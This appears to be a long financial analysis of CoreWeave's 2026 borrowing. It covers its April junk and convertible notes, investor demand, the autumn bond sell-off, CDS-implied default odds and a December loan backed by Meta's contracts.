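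CoreWeave pays only about $115 million a year on this $6.6 billion of debt, but both issues fall due around the same time as several others. The $2.75 billion of 9.75% senior notes is due on 1 October 2031, and the older convertible two months later. In June 2026, CoreWeave priced $1.25 billion and €2 billion of ordinary notes due on 15 July 2032, less than three months before the April convertible is due. Altogether, about $10.6 billion and €2 billion falls due within twelve months. The $3 billion convertible sale reported in September (Hess, 2026, *CoreWeave launches US$3 billion bond sale amid growing revenue, debt*) adds to the debt due soon afterward.

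If the shares are well above the conversion prices of the two older convertibles by then, CoreWeave can settle those notes with shares and will need cash only for the rest. Otherwise, it will have to repay or refinance everything. By the time the April convertible matures, CoreWeave will have collected most of the money from Meta's two orders. New lenders would want to know which customers had signed up for the years after that.

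## How investors received the offering in April 2026

CoreWeave announced and sold both sets of notes on 9 April, in larger amounts than it had planned. Lawyers for the banks believed it was the largest simultaneous sale of junk bonds and convertible notes in history, according to Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises on CoreWeave’s Debt Offerings Totaling US$5.25 Billion* (2026). The size of the sale is an imperfect measure of investor demand because it also depends on how much CoreWeave wanted to borrow.

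Investors knew about the Meta order when they agreed to those terms. The next morning CoreWeave announced a contract with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, so prices from 10 April onward reflect both deals.

### Orders, size and final price

Before banks set the final terms of a bond, they collect orders from investors at a suggested yield. The total, called the order book, is the most direct measure of demand, although investors often order more than they want because they expect to receive only part of it. Neither CoreWeave nor its banks seems to have published the total for the April notes. Estrada reported that CoreWeave's finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, attributed the larger bond sale to heavy demand, but she gave no amount.

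A week later, a $5.7 billion junk bond for data centers backed by Google drew $19 billion of orders, according to Zhitong Finance's *The financing boom for AI infrastructure shows no signs of cooling down!* (2026). Zhitong gave no order total for CoreWeave's offering. Any such total would have to be read alongside the price, because orders depend on it. A later CoreWeave loan attracted about $9 billion of orders, but only at a higher interest rate and on adjusted terms (Tiger Brokers' *Escalating Capital Costs in the AI Arms Race*).

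The increases in size are indirect evidence of investor demand. The senior notes and the convertible notes each grew by $500 million, an increase of 40% for the senior notes and 17% for the convertibles. The banks must have had orders for at least those larger amounts at the final price, but outsiders can't tell how many orders the banks turned away. CoreWeave also had good reason to accept whatever investors offered, since it had a new $21 billion customer order to fill.

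CoreWeave also got a slightly lower rate on the senior notes. Early guidance was about 10%, according to The Next Web's *Meta commits another $21 billion to CoreWeave* (2026), and the final coupon was 9.75%. The difference saves CoreWeave only about $4.4 million a year on $1.75 billion, but a company that borrows 40% more than it planned would normally expect to pay a higher rate.

Guidance for the convertible notes was a coupon of 1.5% to 2%, and CoreWeave agreed to pay 1.75%, the midpoint. By that measure, demand was about what the banks had expected.

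Soon after the March loan, CoreWeave's existing 9% notes due in February 2031 traded at 95.4% of face value, a yield of 10.2%, according to BondbloX's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5bn via Bank Loans Backed by Meta Deal*. The guidance of 10% was therefore close to the yield on its existing debt. Just after the April sale, the same notes traded at 99.6% of face value and yielded 9.1% (BondbloX's *CoreWeave Secures $21bn Agreement with Meta*). A large bond sale often lowers the price of a company's existing bonds, because investors have more to choose from and more creditors share the same assets. CoreWeave's older notes were higher after the April sale, although some of the rise may have come before 9 April.

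### First trading and the banks' option

GMT8 Press (2026) reported that the new senior notes traded at 101.88% of face value at 9:05 a.m. in New York on 10 April. Buyers who had paid face value the day before could sell at a profit of almost 2%. This suggests that CoreWeave could have sold the notes at a lower yield, but banks usually price new bonds slightly low to attract buyers. News of the Anthropic contract that morning may also account for some of the gain.

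The convertible notes had not started trading by then, so the only evidence of their early value is indirect. The banks had an option to buy another $500 million of the notes. Banks often sell the extra notes at the outset, and if the price then falls, they can buy notes back more cheaply in the market than through the option. According to Davis Polk's *CoreWeave $4 billion convertible senior notes offering*, the banks used the whole option, so the notes had probably not fallen below their issue price.

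The sale of the extra notes is weaker evidence of demand on 9 April than it looks, because CoreWeave's shares rose by $10 the next day. If each $1,000 note gained about $5 for every $1 rise in the shares, as in the earlier hedging example, it became worth about $50 more. The banks could then easily have sold the extra notes, even if demand had been only moderate when they set the terms.

### Another $1 billion on 16 April

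CoreWeave returned to the bond market a week later to sell more of the 9.75% notes. The first batch had by then risen above 102, and the banks suggested a price of 101.5 to 102, according to Wallstreetcn's *Two Bond Issuances in One Week!* (2026). By early that afternoon, CoreWeave had announced a sale of $1 billion at 102, the top of the range. It held no road show, the usual round of meetings to present a bond to investors. Mike Talaga, head of credit research at the fund manager Janus Henderson, told The Information, "That's no small feat."

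Buyers paid $1,020 for each $1,000 note. With five and a half years left, or 11 half-yearly payments of $48.75, the yield is twice the half-yearly rate r that solves:

$48.75 × [1 − (1 + r)^−11] ÷ r + $1,000 ÷ (1 + r)^11 = $1,020

The answer is r = 4.64%, a yield of about 9.3% a year. If CoreWeave repaid the notes at face value in October 2030, the earliest it may do so, buyers would earn about 9.2% a year, because they would lose the $20 premium sooner.

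This second sale is the best evidence of demand in April. Investors had seen the first batch trade for a week and knew that CoreWeave had just borrowed $5.75 billion, yet they lent it another $1 billion at a yield almost half a percentage point lower than in the first sale. At the new price, the first buyers had gained about $35 million at CoreWeave's expense.

Part of the improvement came from the wider market. War in the Middle East had made some companies postpone bond sales, but borrowing costs fell generally in mid-April as hopes of a lasting peace grew. Zhitong reported that junk bond yields had returned to their prewar level. CoreWeave also had more to show investors by the time The Information described the month's fundraising. Besides the Anthropic contract, the trading firm Jane Street had invested $1 billion in the company and promised to spend $6 billion on its cloud services.

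### The share price on 9 and 10 April

The share price is a poor measure of demand for the notes, because shareholders can gain without limit if CoreWeave grows, while senior noteholders receive only interest and principal. A rising share price still helps noteholders, since CoreWeave can raise more cash by selling shares if it needs to.

The shares closed at $92 on 9 April, up 3.49% on a day when the S&P 500 index of large American companies rose 0.61%, according to The Motley Fool's *Stock Market Today, April 9* (2026). Trading was about two and a half times as heavy as usual. The shares had moved a good deal before the close:

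- They rose more than 8% before the market opened, then lost the gain (Stocktwits' *CRWV Stock Reverses Gains After Expanded $21B Deal With Meta*).
- By mid-morning they were down 0.5% at $88.46, after an early high of $92.64, according to Martin (2026), in *CoreWeave Doubles Down on Meta, Data Center Partnership*.
- They recovered in the afternoon.

*Meta, CoreWeave deepen AI cloud partnership with fresh $21 billion deal* (Singh, 2026) reported the Meta deal and the debt offering together, while CoreWeave's shares were still up 3.4% before the market opened. The timing therefore doesn't support crediting the early rise to Meta and blaming the later reversal on the debt. During the day, hedge funds that bought the convertible notes were probably selling shares, and the banks behind the capped call were probably buying them.

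Duca and colleagues found an average share price fall of 4.59% for convertibles sold mainly to arbitrage funds. CoreWeave's shares beat the market by about 2.9 percentage points. If its convertible had the average effect, the Meta order raised the shares by about 7.5%, close to their highest gain before the opening. This estimate is rough because the average is old and covers very different companies, so the true effects of the order and the convertible could be quite different.

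The next day's share move is easier to interpret. The shares rose 11% to $102, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Will Use CoreWeave’s AI Capacity to Power Claude* (2026), while the S&P 500 barely moved. *CoreWeave strikes AI cloud deal with Anthropic, shares rise* (Sophia, 2026) reports that they were up about 4% in early trading on news of the Anthropic deal. Intrator called the deal a "multibillion-dollar contract" but gave no figure.

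The shares rose three times as much on the day of this contract, whose size is unknown, as on the day of the $21 billion Meta order. Investors may have valued a new customer more than a larger order from an existing one. Some of the rise could also have been a rebound as pressure from short selling eased. Estrada reported that Morningstar put the shares' fair value at $97, slightly below their closing price that day.

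### Why fund managers bought the senior notes

Talaga told The Information that the demand came partly from confidence in customers such as Meta. Bond investors had worried about paying for data centers that had not been built yet, but he said, "We're OK taking construction risk because the demand is behind it." His firm had invested early in CoreWeave, so he was also defending his own decision.

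Confidence in Meta can explain why investors were willing to lend at all, since CoreWeave can't repay the notes unless its customers pay. But investors don't seem to have treated the notes as if Meta guaranteed them, because other data center bonds sold in April with closer ties to a technology giant paid far less interest.

| Bond | Sold | Amount | Yield at sale | Who supports the payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
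| CoreWeave, first batch | 9 April | $1.75 billion | 9.75% | CoreWeave and some subsidiaries |
| CoreWeave, second batch | 16 April | $1 billion | about 9.3% | CoreWeave and some subsidiaries |
| Meridian, Indiana | 16 April | $5.7 billion | 6.25% | A tenant whose lease Google guarantees |
| Tract and Fleet, Nevada | 28 April | $4.59 billion | 6.74% | An expected lease to Nvidia |

On 16 April, investors demanded about 3 percentage points more from CoreWeave than from Meridian. White & Case's *High yield bond markets ride the data center boom* (2026) explains that Google covers the rent if Meridian's tenant stops paying. In many such bonds, the rent also goes into an account controlled by a trustee, who sets aside money for lenders first. Buyers of CoreWeave's notes have neither protection. The two bonds differ in other ways, including the buildings and chips they pay for, but the gap suggests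 that investors understood how indirect their claim on Meta was.

The high coupon is a simpler explanation. EconoTimes' *CoreWeave’s High-Yield Bond Yield Reaches 15% as Borrowing Costs Rise* (2026) put the average junk bond yield at 8.41% in mid-October, the highest in 18 months. The April average must have been lower, so CoreWeave's 9.75% was at least 1.3 points above it. The fund manager Insight Investment calculated that other AI-related junk bonds also offered extra yield, with the group about 1.2 points above the overall junk market and 0.9 points above other bonds with single-B ratings (Insight Investment's *Is high yield at less risk from AI*). In February it had used computer models to identify CoreWeave as a possible bargain, though whether it was one depends on the chance of default.

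Talaga's next reason has more to do with how employers judge fund managers. A manager who owned no junk bonds from AI companies would fall behind the market whenever those bonds did well. Janus Henderson estimated that AI companies' share of the $1.5 trillion junk bond market had grown from 0.8% to 2.3% since the start of the year, or from about $12 billion to $35 billion. CoreWeave's two April sales of senior notes came to $2.75 billion, about 8% of that $35 billion, so its debt was hard to avoid.

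AI companies sold $26.6 billion of junk bonds in the first four months of 2026, more than twice as much as in all of 2025, according to White & Case. Some investors may have bought CoreWeave's bonds because AI bonds were scarce, but with so many being sold, the scarcity can't have lasted long. Fund managers seem to have been catching up with a fast-growing part of the market, and that kind of demand weakens once they own enough, even if nothing goes wrong at CoreWeave.

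Talaga also pointed to funds that normally buy the bonds of companies like Apple and Microsoft and had begun buying data center project debt for the extra yield. This fits Meridian better than CoreWeave, because those funds wanted projects backed by the same safe companies. They could get closer exposure to Meta's credit through CoreWeave's March loan, which was rated investment grade.

The coupon was probably the most important of these reasons. Investors accepted the risk because they had confidence in Meta and other customers, and the pressure to keep up with the market helps explain why they bought $1 billion more at short notice.

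### Who wanted the convertible notes

The convertible notes appealed partly to a different group of investors. Venu Krishna, a strategist at Barclays, said in Invezz's *AI financing fuels record US convertible bond boom* (2026) that hedge funds and large asset managers dominate the market for convertibles. The hedge funds seek volatility, while the asset managers want an investment that rises with AI companies.

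CoreWeave's shares suited both kinds of convertible note buyer, since they had moved 11% in a day and belonged to one of the best-known AI companies. No list of the buyers is public, so hedge funds' share of the $4 billion is unknown. Hedged buyers need less confidence in CoreWeave than senior noteholders do, so the convertible note sale on 9 April is weaker evidence that lenders trusted the company than the smaller senior note sale that day.

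### Investors who urged caution

Fund managers rarely explain in public why they didn't buy a bond, and none seems to have done so for CoreWeave's April notes. Several questioned AI debt in general. Cambridge Associates, which advises large investors, wrote in *Should Credit Investors Be Concerned About Rising AI-Related Debt Issuance?* that the extra yield on corporate debt was historically low and did not compensate enough for the risks. It was assessing the credit market as a whole, and CoreWeave paid a much higher yield than most borrowers.

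The rapid growth in data center debt pushed some managers to buy in April, but it worried David Forgash, who runs leveraged finance at the bond manager Pimco. In Bloomberg's *Pimco Says Junk Debt for Data Centers Diverging Into Two Markets* (2026), he said this debt made up about 4% of the junk market in late May, up from nothing a year earlier, and that investors expected it to reach 10% within two years. He urged caution because winners and losers were starting to emerge.

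Brett Kozlowski, a portfolio manager at GW&K Investment Management, described AI debt in Bloomberg's *AI Juggernaut Rumbles on Even as Markets Whipsaw* (2026) as a "self-fulfilling bull market", in which investors fund whatever companies issue and companies then issue more. If he was right, strong demand in April was partly a response to earlier strong demand, which makes it weaker evidence that CoreWeave can repay.

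On 28 April, CoreWeave's new notes fell to 98.63 cents on the dollar after a report that OpenAI had missed its own targets for users and sales, according to Treasury & Risk's *Data Center-Tied Debt Slides* (2026). At that price they yielded about 10.1%. Investors who had paid 102 cents on 16 April had lost about $34 on each $1,000 note, or four months' interest.

John Lloyd, a portfolio manager at Janus Henderson, thought OpenAI would remain a major source of demand despite the report, and the notes were back at 101.7 in May (BondbloX's *CoreWeave’s Losses Widen in 1Q2026, Forecast Disappoints* (2026)). Meta's order had not changed on 28 April, but the notes fell because their holders depend on all of CoreWeave's customers and on other investors' willingness to keep lending to AI companies.

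## What yields and default insurance showed by late 2026

CoreWeave's 9.75% notes were back above face value in May 2026. Five months later they traded at 81 cents on the dollar. By late November, the price of insuring CoreWeave's debt implied that the company would probably default within five years. The following week, investors placed more than $10 billion of orders for a $4.35 billion CoreWeave loan tied to its work for Meta.

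### Borrowing over the summer

CoreWeave sold more senior notes in June, on terms close to April's. It priced $1.25 billion at 9.625% and €2 billion at 8.5%, all at face value and due on 15 July 2032, according to Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises on CoreWeave’s Pricing of US$1.25 Billion of Senior Notes* (2026). Annual interest is about $120 million on the dollar notes and €170 million on the euro notes. The dollar coupon was slightly below the 9.75% of 9 April but above the 9.3% yield that buyers accepted a week later.

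The lower coupon on the euro notes probably has little to do with CoreWeave, because even safe borrowers generally pay less interest in euros than in dollars. But borrowing in euros exposes CoreWeave to currency risk. If the euro rises against the dollar, the company will need more dollars to repay the notes, unless it has hedged.

Lenders were also relaxed about other debt that depends on CoreWeave. Applied Digital, which builds data centers, raised $1.59 billion of junk bonds at a 7% yield for a CoreWeave site in North Dakota, six months after investors had demanded 10% on the same project. Stan (2026), in *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months*, treated this as a fall in CoreWeave's own costs. The debt is Applied Digital's, although CoreWeave pays for the building.

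In July, CoreWeave had to raise the yield on a new loan above 10% to sell it. This was probably the $2.6 billion loan it completed in August at 5.5 percentage points over SOFR, since selling that loan at a discount could have lifted its yield above 10%. If so, lenders with a claim on chips and customer contracts were getting a higher yield than buyers of the unsecured June notes had accepted a month earlier. The short contracts behind the August loan explain some of the difference, but investors had probably also become warier.

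### The convertible and share sales of September

On 17 September, CoreWeave announced plans to sell $3 billion of convertible notes, with an option for the initial buyers to take $500 million more. It also started a program to sell up to 35 million new shares gradually on the stock market. At the previous day's closing price, the shares would have raised about $2.92 billion, according to KSL's *CoreWeave launches $3 billion convertible debt sale*. CoreWeave presented the share program as a step toward an investment-grade credit profile.

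The amount the program can raise depends on the share price, which was about $83 at the time, up 16% for the year. At the 25 November close of $42.57, the same 35 million shares would have raised only about $1.5 billion. CoreWeave can therefore raise the least from shareholders when lenders are most worried about it.

The April notes began to fall in the week of that announcement. KSL's *CoreWeave shares, bonds headed for steep weekly losses* reported on 16 October that they were about to fall for a fifth week in a row. The new convertible may not have started the decline, because the Federal Reserve also raised interest rates in September, for the first time since 2023, and higher rates lower the price of existing bonds.

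### The fall in October

On 14 October the April notes traded at 81 cents on the dollar and yielded more than 15%, according to MarketWatch's *CoreWeave's AI bonds tumble, raising red flags for the wider market* (2026). CoreWeave's shares fell 15.5% the same day. Investors who had paid $1,020 for a note on 16 April had lost $210, more than two years' interest. The next day the yield briefly passed 16%, which corresponds to a price just below 79 cents.

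News reports often give a yield for "CoreWeave's bonds" without naming the issue. The company has several issues of senior notes, and their yields differ a little because they mature at different times.

| Date in 2026 | Notes | Price, in cents on the dollar | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 April | 9.75% due October 2031 | 100 | 9.75% |
| 16 April | 9.75% due October 2031 | 102 | about 9.3% |
| June | 9.625% due July 2032 | 100 | 9.625% |
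| 14 October | 9.75% due October 2031 | 81 | over 15% |
| 15 October | 9.75% due October 2031 | just under 79 (calculated) | over 16% |
| Early November | 9.625% due July 2032 | about 76 (calculated) | over 16% |
| 24–25 November | 9% due February 2031 | 76.6 | about 18% |
| 3 December | 9.625% due July 2032 | 79.25 | about 15.3% (calculated) |

In *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market*, Phillips and Peck (2026) called the immediate cause of the fall on 14 October "tough to pinpoint". A high inflation figure that morning had briefly pushed the yield on ten-year US government debt above 5.3%. Analysts at BCA Research thought this hurt CoreWeave more than other technology companies because CoreWeave is heavily indebted and depends on future demand for data centers.

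Interest rates can explain only part of the fall. Government bond yields came back down before the end of the day, but CoreWeave's notes and shares did not recover. An exchange-traded fund that tracks the junk bond market had lost just over 0.2% in 2026, counting interest, while the April notes had lost about a fifth of their price.

Craig Manchuck, a portfolio manager at Osterweis Capital Management, told MarketWatch that investors feared CoreWeave had borrowed too much too fast and might run out of ways to raise more. CoreWeave planned to spend $35 billion to $39 billion on equipment and data centers in 2026, so it needed lenders to keep lending. It reported $35.6 billion of debt at the end of June, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). News reports in October put the figure at about $50 billion, but some of them included other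 obligations.

The higher yield matters to CoreWeave mainly because any new notes would have to match it. David Royal, chief investment officer at the financial company Thrivent, said of AI companies that borrow for short periods, "You can't refinance it at 15%." Replacing the $2.75 billion of April notes at 15.3% would raise the annual interest from $268 million to about $421 million. This helps explain why CoreWeave ruled out new unsecured debt in November.

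Investors were also losing confidence in CoreWeave's whole industry. Reuters' *CoreWeave shares, bonds slide further as AI debt fears mount* (2026) reports that on 15 October the research firm Gartner predicted that about 80% of neoclouds, the newer companies that rent out AI chips, could shut down by 2030. Gartner expects AI companies to earn too little to justify everything they plan to build.

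By then, investors were pricing the notes as if they had a lower rating. "They're rated higher but they're trading more like triple-C," said Brian Therien, an analyst at Edward Jones. S&P had rated the April notes B, the grade above CCC. On 13 October, CCC bonds paid an average of 12.67 percentage points more than US government debt, and junk bonds as a whole paid 3.16 points more. CoreWeave's notes paid roughly 10 points more than government debt. The gap for CCC bonds had been about 9 points in May, so investors were avoiding weak borrowers in general, not just CoreWeave.

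CoreWeave replied that its backlog "more than supports all of our debt obligations". Intrator told employees in a memo that markets sometimes misunderstand new kinds of technology company and "act irrationally". Around the same time, his co-founder Brannin McBee told the Financial Times that the company wanted an investment-grade rating because it would give access to "unlimited" capital.

### The record low in November

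By 6 November the 9.625% notes due in 2032 yielded more than 16%. *What CoreWeave's 16% bond yield says about AI debt* (Owen, 2026) summarizes a CNBC report that attributed the high yield to politics. Democrats had just won control of Congress and the governorships of Ohio, Texas and Georgia, where companies plan to build many of their data centers. Goldman Sachs estimated that construction moratoriums could affect 45% of planned US capacity.

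A moratorium could stop CoreWeave from opening sites it needs for customers it has already signed, but it would also make the company's existing sites scarcer and more valuable. Investors seem to have worried more about the delays.

The lowest prices came later that month. *CoreWeave Can Now Borrow at 7% With Meta's Name on the Loan* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that CoreWeave's 9% notes due in February 2031, sold in July 2025, fell to 76.6 cents on the dollar on 24 November and yielded 18% the next day. A price of 76.6 cents implies a yield of about 17%, so the price probably fell further, to about 74 cents. The April notes have the same rank and mature only eight months later. If they also yielded 17% to 18%, they were worth 74 to 77 cents.

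Holders of the April convertible notes probably lost more. With the shares at $42.57, each $1,000 note converted into only $356 of shares. Valued as an ordinary bond at an 18% yield, the note was worth about $430, because its 1.75% coupon pays very little before 2032. The option to convert would add only a little to that, because the shares were so far below the $119.60 conversion price. A hedge fund that had kept five shares short per note since April would have made about $247 on them, covering a good part of its loss on the note.

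Some stock investors were far more hopeful. *CoreWeave (NASDAQ: CRWV) Credit Default Swaps Signal 68% Default Risk* (Prior, 2026) reports that analysts' average price target for the shares was still $114.45 at the end of November. Shareholders and lenders can reasonably disagree this much because the shares could be worth several times their November price if CoreWeave survives and grows, while a noteholder can never receive more than the promised interest and principal.

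### From a CDS spread to a chance of default

A credit default swap (CDS) works much like insurance on a company's debt. The buyer pays an annual price, called the spread, and the seller covers the buyer's loss if the company defaults. On 25 November the spread on five years of protection against a CoreWeave default reached a record 1,314 basis points, or 13.14% of the amount insured per year. From this spread, analysts estimated a 68% chance of default within five years.

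Suppose an investor insures $10 million of CoreWeave debt at that price, and that creditors would recover 40% in a default, a standard assumption. The investor pays $1.314 million a year, and the seller would have to pay out $6 million if CoreWeave defaulted. The seller breaks even if the yearly chance of default is:

$1.314 million ÷ $6 million = 21.9%

In general terms:

Yearly default risk ≈ spread ÷ (1 − recovery rate)

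Five years at 21.9% do not add up to 110%, because a company can default in its third year only if it has survived the first two. If the risk is constant throughout, the chance of default within five years is:

1 − e^(−0.219 × 5) = about 67%

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. The small difference from the reported 68% probably comes from details such as how analysts discount future payments. Ehsan also mentions an estimate of more than 70%. Treating the 21.9% as a risk that CoreWeave faces once a year, instead of continuously, gives 71%, so the two estimates may differ mainly in method.

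The same formula gives these results for earlier dates, again assuming 40% recovery:

| Date in 2026 | Spread, in basis points | Implied chance of default within five years |
|---|---|---|
| End of June | 547 | 37% |
| 12 October | 881 | 52% |
| Mid-October | about 1,200 | 63% |
| 5 November | 1,289 | 66% |
| 25 November | 1,314 | 67% |

Reuters reported on 15 October that a spread of around 1,000 basis points implied a nearly 63% chance of default, but this formula gives about 57%. The 63% fits the spread of about 1,200 basis points in another Reuters report, which Slashdot's *CoreWeave's Debt Stress Tests Private Credit's AI Financing Boom* (2026) quotes.

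Owen's *What CoreWeave's CDS spike means for AI debt* (2026) cites Gavan Nolan of S&P Global Market Intelligence, who says a spread of 1,000 or more is generally a sign of distress. Few large technology companies were near that level. In early November, when CoreWeave's spread was about 1,100, Oracle's was 298 and Nvidia's was 139.

### Why the real chance is probably lower

The 68% is the chance of default at which a CDS seller would break even on average, not a forecast. Sellers normally want a profit for taking the risk. As Owen points out, a higher spread can mean that investors expect more defaults or simply want more compensation for the risk.

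Sellers of default insurance on CoreWeave have good reason to charge more than their expected loss. A default might well come from a collapse in AI spending that also hurt their other investments, and people pay more to avoid losses that arrive together. Suppose a seller believes that the chance of default is 12% a year. With a 60% loss in a default, its expected loss is 12% × 60%, or 7.2% a year. If it charges 13.14%, the other 5.9 points are its pay for bearing the risk. The formula treats the whole 13.14% as expected loss and gives a 67% chance of default over five years, while the seller's own forecast is about 45%. No one can observe how much of the actual spread is expected loss and how much is pay for risk.

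Demand for protection can raise the spread too. Banks and funds that already hold a lot of CoreWeave debt may buy CDS to limit their losses, even if they expect the company to survive.

The result also depends heavily on the assumed recovery:

| Assumed recovery | Yearly default risk | Chance of default within five years |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 17.5% | 58% |
| 40% | 21.9% | 67% |
| 60% | 32.9% | 81% |

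For a given spread, a lower assumed recovery implies a lower chance of default, because each default costs the seller of the insurance more and fewer defaults are enough to justify the spread. S&P estimated a recovery of about 25% for CoreWeave's first senior notes. With that figure, the implied chance of default falls to 58%, before subtracting any compensation for risk.

The bond yields do not independently confirm the 68%, because traders keep bond and CDS prices in line and both include the same compensation for risk. An investor who buys a CoreWeave bond and insures it with a CDS removes most of the default risk, so the investor should earn about as much as on government debt. In November, the 18% yield minus the 13% CDS spread left about 5%, close to what US government bonds had paid in October.

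Changes in the spread are more informative than its level. Assuming 25% recovery, the spread implied a default risk of about 7.3% a year at the end of June and 17.5% in late November. Investors may have begun demanding more compensation for each unit of risk over those months, but that is unlikely to explain the whole increase.

### The Meta-backed loan of December 2026

CoreWeave told analysts in November that its next loan would be investment grade, cover more than 90% of the related spending and yield 7% to 7.5%, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *CoreWeave: Meta's Name on the Loan, and Whose Risk Under It* (2026). If the loan were $4.35 billion, CoreWeave would have to fund less than $500 million of the spending itself, which would help because it had stopped selling unsecured debt.

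Morgan Stanley and the Japanese bank MUFG sold the six-year loan to investors. The borrower is a separate company, and the collateral is the chips that CoreWeave installs for Meta. The money stays in an escrow account until CoreWeave uses it to buy Nvidia GPUs for a data center it runs with Core Scientific in Dalton, Georgia. The borrower repays the loan gradually, much as in CoreWeave's earlier contract-backed loans.

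The loan has an investment-grade rating, although all three main agencies rate CoreWeave itself as junk. The loan's rating matters partly because many insurance companies have to keep most of their money in investment-grade debt. The banks had approached insurers as well as managers of collateralized loan obligations, which are funds that buy loans with money they raise by selling bonds.

| | Size | Margin over the benchmark rate | Price, in cents on the dollar | Yield |
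|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early discussions, late November | $4.5 billion | not set | not set | 7% to 7.5% |
| Offer to investors, 30 November | $4.3 billion | 3.25 points | 98.5 to 99 | 7.6% or more |
| Final terms, 3 December | $4.35 billion | 3 points | 98.75 | about 7.4% (calculated) |

The opening offer, reported in 金融界's *CoreWeave以Meta GPU租约抵押寻求43亿美元贷款 收益率7.6%* (2026), was slightly more generous to lenders than the terms in early discussions. Orders passed $8 billion, and the banks closed the order book five hours early, at noon on 3 December, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Sets Terms on $4.3 Billion GPU-Backed Loan as Stock Slips* (2026). Orders finally totalled more than $10 billion, according to 金融界's *认购订单超100亿美元！CoreWeave(CRWV.US)完成43.5亿美元贷款，凭Meta合同与AI芯片担保获投资级定价* (2026), and CoreWeave was able to cut the margin by a quarter of a point. This saves it about $11 million a year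 at first. It received about $4.3 billion after the discount but before fees.

金融界 also wrote that the structure keeps the debt off CoreWeave's balance sheet, which is probably wrong. The structure may limit what lenders can claim from the parent, but companies normally include the debts of subsidiaries they control in their own accounts. CoreWeave's accounts for the end of June listed $3.7 billion of "nonrecourse" debt, on which lenders have no claim on the parent, alongside $31.4 billion of other debt, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yield Briefly Tops 16% as Earnings Week Begins* (2026).

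Early reports did not identify which Meta order supports the loan. The $21 billion commitment from April is a likely candidate, because CoreWeave had already pledged at least $19 billion of Meta contracts to the March lenders. If so, lenders who rank ahead of the April noteholders now have a claim on part of the contract that CoreWeave announced the day it sold those notes.

Noteholders nevertheless seem to have welcomed the loan. The 9.625% notes due in 2032 rose from a low of 71.75 cents in the last week of November to 79.25 cents on 3 December. The CDS spread fell by more than two percentage points that week, to about 11%, but remained more than twice its June level. The shares rose as much as 10.9% on the day the banks offered the loan, according to 信報's *CoreWeave尋求43億美元貸款 以Meta合約晶片擔保* (2026), and closed at $54.62 on 3 December. News about other AI companies may have helped, but noteholders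 also had reason to be relieved that CoreWeave could still pay for the chips its customers had ordered.

### What the gap between 7% and 18% measures

In late November, investors could expect about 7% on the planned loan and 18% on CoreWeave's 9% notes. Ehsan explains that both yields can be right, because only the loan is backed by Meta's credit and the hardware. The comparison exaggerates the gap a little, since it uses an early estimate for the loan and the lowest price for the notes. On 3 December the loan yielded about 7.4% and the 2032 notes about 15.3%, a gap of about 8 percentage points instead of 11. On $4.35 billion, that is still almost $350 million a year.

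Meta's credit is only one of the differences between the two kinds of debt:

| | December loan | 9% notes |
|---|---|---|
| Borrower | A separate company | The parent |
| Collateral | Chips installed for Meta | None |
| Final payment | 2032 | February 2031 |
| Repayment of principal | Gradual | All at the end |
| Interest | Floating | Fixed |
| Rating | Investment grade | Junk |

A single comparison cannot show how much each difference contributes. A loan priced in the same week and secured on similar chips, but relying on a contract with a customer with weak credit, would help separate the value of Meta's promise from that of the collateral.

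The repayment schedule has a limited effect on the fair interest rate. CoreWeave and its lenders assumed that the average dollar of the March loan would be repaid in just over three years, and the December loan may be similar. Lenders who are repaid sooner face less total risk, but they also collect interest for fewer years. If the risk of default is the same every year, the fair yearly rate is about the same for a short loan as for a long one. Early repayment justifies a lower rate mainly if the risk grows over time, which is plausible here because CoreWeave has so much debt due in 2031 and 2032 and its chips will be worth less by then.

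Comparing the gap with its size in the spring removes some of these problems. Just after the March loan, which Meta's contracts also supported, CoreWeave's 9% notes yielded 10.2%. By late November, their yield had risen by 7 to 8 points. Over roughly the same period, the margin on Meta-backed loans rose by only three-quarters of a point, from 2.25 to 3, plus the effect of the discount. Both Meta-backed loans had collateral, a separate borrower and gradual repayment, so these features alone don't explain why the gap grew. Investors had lost a great deal of confidence in CoreWeave but very little in Meta's payments.

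Collateral does become more valuable as default becomes more likely, so some of the wider gap reflects the chips as well as Meta. Lenders also had to believe that Meta's payments would keep coming if CoreWeave failed. At the CDS spread of about 11% in early December, the implied risk of default was about 18% a year. The loan pays roughly 3.35 points a year more than its benchmark rate, including the discount. That covers the lenders' expected losses only if a CoreWeave default would cost them no more than:

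3.35% ÷ 18.3% = about 18% of the loan

Holders of CoreWeave's senior notes could expect to lose 60% to 75% of their money in a default. The December lenders were therefore either counting on recovering at least four-fifths of theirs, or they thought a default was much less likely than the CDS price implied.

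## Do long-term contracts make the debt safe?

When CoreWeave's notes fell in price in October 2026, the company said its backlog more than supported its debts. The totals support that claim. According to Dina, CoreWeave had about $132.5 billion of revenue backlog and $46.9 billion of debt at the end of September, or roughly $2.80 of promised revenue for every dollar it owed.

Much of that revenue won't be available to lenders, because CoreWeave has to spend money to earn it. The Foreign Policy Journal reported third-quarter EBITDA of $2.26 billion, or 62 cents per dollar of revenue. At that margin, the backlog would leave about $82 billion after running costs. That would have to cover debt repayments, interest and the equipment CoreWeave still has to buy to fill signed orders.

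CoreWeave argues that it builds for customers who have already signed contracts, so it knows where the money to repay its lenders will come from. This works if the customers pay, CoreWeave delivers on time, the income covers running costs, interest and principal, and the chips keep earning until the loans are repaid. Repayment of the unsecured notes also depends on enough cash reaching the parent company and on CoreWeave being able to refinance.

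### Whether customers will pay

Meta can easily afford its orders. Ehsan puts Meta's planned capital spending for 2026 at $135 billion to $145 billion, and its two orders from CoreWeave come to about $6 billion a year, or roughly 4% of that. Meta pays for data centers with cash from its own business, as Global Data Center Hub points out, so it could keep paying even if investors lost interest in AI. The larger risk is that CoreWeave gives Meta a reason not to pay, by delivering late or running the capacity badly.

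AI laboratories are riskier customers. OpenAI spends more than it earns, so its payments to CoreWeave depend partly on continued funding from investors, who have no obligation to CoreWeave. A take-or-pay contract makes it expensive for a customer to back out, but CoreWeave may still not be paid if the customer runs out of money.

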